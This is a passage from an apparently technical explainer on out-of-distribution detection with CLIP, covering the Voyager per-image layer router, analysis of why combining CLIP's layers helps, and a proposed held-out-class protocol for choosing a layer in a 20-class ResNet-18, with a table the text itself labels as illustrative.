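Rai and colleagues choose one subset for each dataset and use it for every image. De la Jara and colleagues argue that this is still too rigid, because one image may need early layers while another is already clear at the final layer. Their method, Voyager, trains a small network called a router to choose a subset for each image:

1. List the subsets of CLIP's layers that contain the final layer and up to eight others. ViT-B/16 has 1,981 of them.
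2. For each subset, find the threshold that accepts 95% of the known training images. Express every score as its distance from that threshold, divided by the standard deviation of the known scores, so that subsets are comparable.
3. Train the router on known images and outliers. It learns to pick subsets that put known images above the threshold and outliers below it.
4. For a new image, let the router choose a subset, and use that subset's average score. The full system averages the results of five routers.

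The training data consisted of four images of each known class and 5,078 photographs from Wikimedia Commons. De la Jara and colleagues found the photographs automatically by searching for animals, plants and objects at least two steps away from every known class in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings.

The next table compares ways of choosing a subset of layers in ViT-B/16. The scores come from a variant of MCM that also uses parts of the image, and the unknowns again come from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and textures.

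| How the subset is chosen | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Final layer only | 45.6% |
| One subset for all images, chosen with the web photographs | 34.6% |
| For each image, the subset with the highest score | 28.9% |
| For each image, by the router | 18.9% |
| For each image, by an oracle | 7.1% |

The router improved on the best fixed choice by almost 16 points with the same layers and outliers. A classifier trained directly to tell web photographs from known images had an FPR95 of more than 54%, so the router must do more than recognise web photographs.

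However, Voyager needs outliers, so it only partly solves the problem of choosing layers without them. When De la Jara and colleagues used small crops of known images as outliers instead of web photographs, FPR95 rose to 26.7%. That is still better than the entropy rule's 30.7%, but the two results use different versions of MCM.

The gain also varies with the model. On ViT-B/32, the router's FPR95 was 28.6%, almost the same as the entropy rule's 29.0%, and its AUROC was a point lower. The settings for ViT-B/16 were chosen because they gave the best results on the same test sets, so the 18.9% may be somewhat optimistic. Routers trained from new random starting points averaged 19.9%.

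### Why CLIP is different

Meza De la Jara and colleagues explain CLIP's gains with two measurements. The first, SVCCA, finds linear combinations of two layers' activations that correlate strongly, and gives a high similarity if the layers contain much the same information. As layers get further apart, similarity falls faster in CLIP than in supervised transformers. Combining layers therefore adds more information in CLIP.

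The second measurement is how often two layers predict the same class. In CLIP's ViT-B models, layers agree over a wide range of depths, so their scores can be averaged without much conflict. In a supervised transformer, agreement is mostly limited to neighbouring layers. Its layers give nearly equal probabilities to all classes until near the end of the network, so including an earlier layer in the average is close to adding a constant.

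Learning from captions can't fully explain CLIP's pattern, because SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder also learn from captions but don't show it. The supervised results may also reflect applying the final classifier to earlier layers without retraining it. A distance score fitted separately at each layer might detect unknown classes better.

There is little reason so far to expect the entropy rule to work on K-way networks. Averaging hardly helped the supervised transformers, even when the experimenters could see the results of every combination. A well-trained K-way classifier also gives most known images a top probability close to 1, so its final layer already has low entropy and the rule would probably change little.

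CLIP and K-way networks also differ on near unknowns. The entropy rule raised CLIP's AUROC from 73.5% to 81.0% on NINCO and from 62.7% to 70.4% on SSB-hard. But CLIP started low, and the improved figures are close to those of the maximum logit on an ordinary ResNet-50 (80.4% and 72.5%). For K-way networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that adding earlier layers to h improved detection of far unknowns up to a point, but did not improve detection of near ones and sometimes made it worse. Its method counts how many of an image's features fall outside the ranges found in the known classes.

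### A protocol for a 20-class classifier

Holding out classes is the most direct option for a K-way network, because it measures detection instead of relying on a statistic that may not track it. Mondal and colleagues used it only to tune scores on h, but an engineer can treat the layer as one more setting. For a ResNet-18 with 20 classes, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Fix the score and a short list of candidates in advance. Here the score is the Mahalanobis distance on L2-normalized features, and the candidates are h, the averaged stage 3 maps, and the mean of the two scores after scaling each to the same spread on known images.
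2. Divide the 20 classes at random into five groups of four.
3. For each group, train a new network from scratch on the other 16 classes. Removing four outputs from the existing network isn't enough, because its features have already learned to separate those classes. Starting from weights trained on similar classes causes the same problem.
4. Fit every candidate on the training images of the 16 classes. Measure its AUROC with fresh images of those classes as known and images of the other four as unknown.
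5. Replace h only if a candidate beats it in all five groups, and by more than the results change when the same network is trained again with a different random start.
6. Fit the chosen candidate on the original 20-class network, and set the threshold with known images.

The following AUROCs are made up to show how the decision works.

| Held-out group | h | Stage 3 | Stage 3 and h |
|---|---|---|---|
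| 1 | 86.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 90.1% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 78.8% | 83.6% | 80.2% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Average | 84.4% | 85.6% | 85.4% |

Stage 3 has the highest average but scores below h in two groups, so its advantage depends on which classes are unknown. The combination scores 0.8 to 1.4 points above h in every group. The engineer should choose the combination if retraining changes the results by only about 0.3 points, but keep h if it changes them by 2 points. If the groups were independent, a candidate no better than h would beat it in all five by luck about once in 32 tries. This is only a rough guide because the groups share most of their training images, and comparing more candidates makes a lucky win more likely. The engineer should also record the maximum logit, since a better layer is of little use if this simpler score beats it.

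Training takes most of the time, and computing the scores adds little. Training five networks, each on 80% of the images, takes about four times as long as training the original. Holding out one class at a time would take 19 times as long as the original, and repeating each run to measure random variation would double either time.

The protocol can't show how well a layer detects unknowns that don't resemble the held-out classes. It mostly measures detection of near unknowns, so it could reject an early layer that would have been excellent at detecting drawings, X-rays or images from a faulty camera. The protocol also retrains the networks on only 16 classes, and a network that has to make fewer distinctions may discard information that the 20-class network keeps. The ranking of layers may therefore be slightly different on the original network, and the operator can't check this without real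 unknowns.
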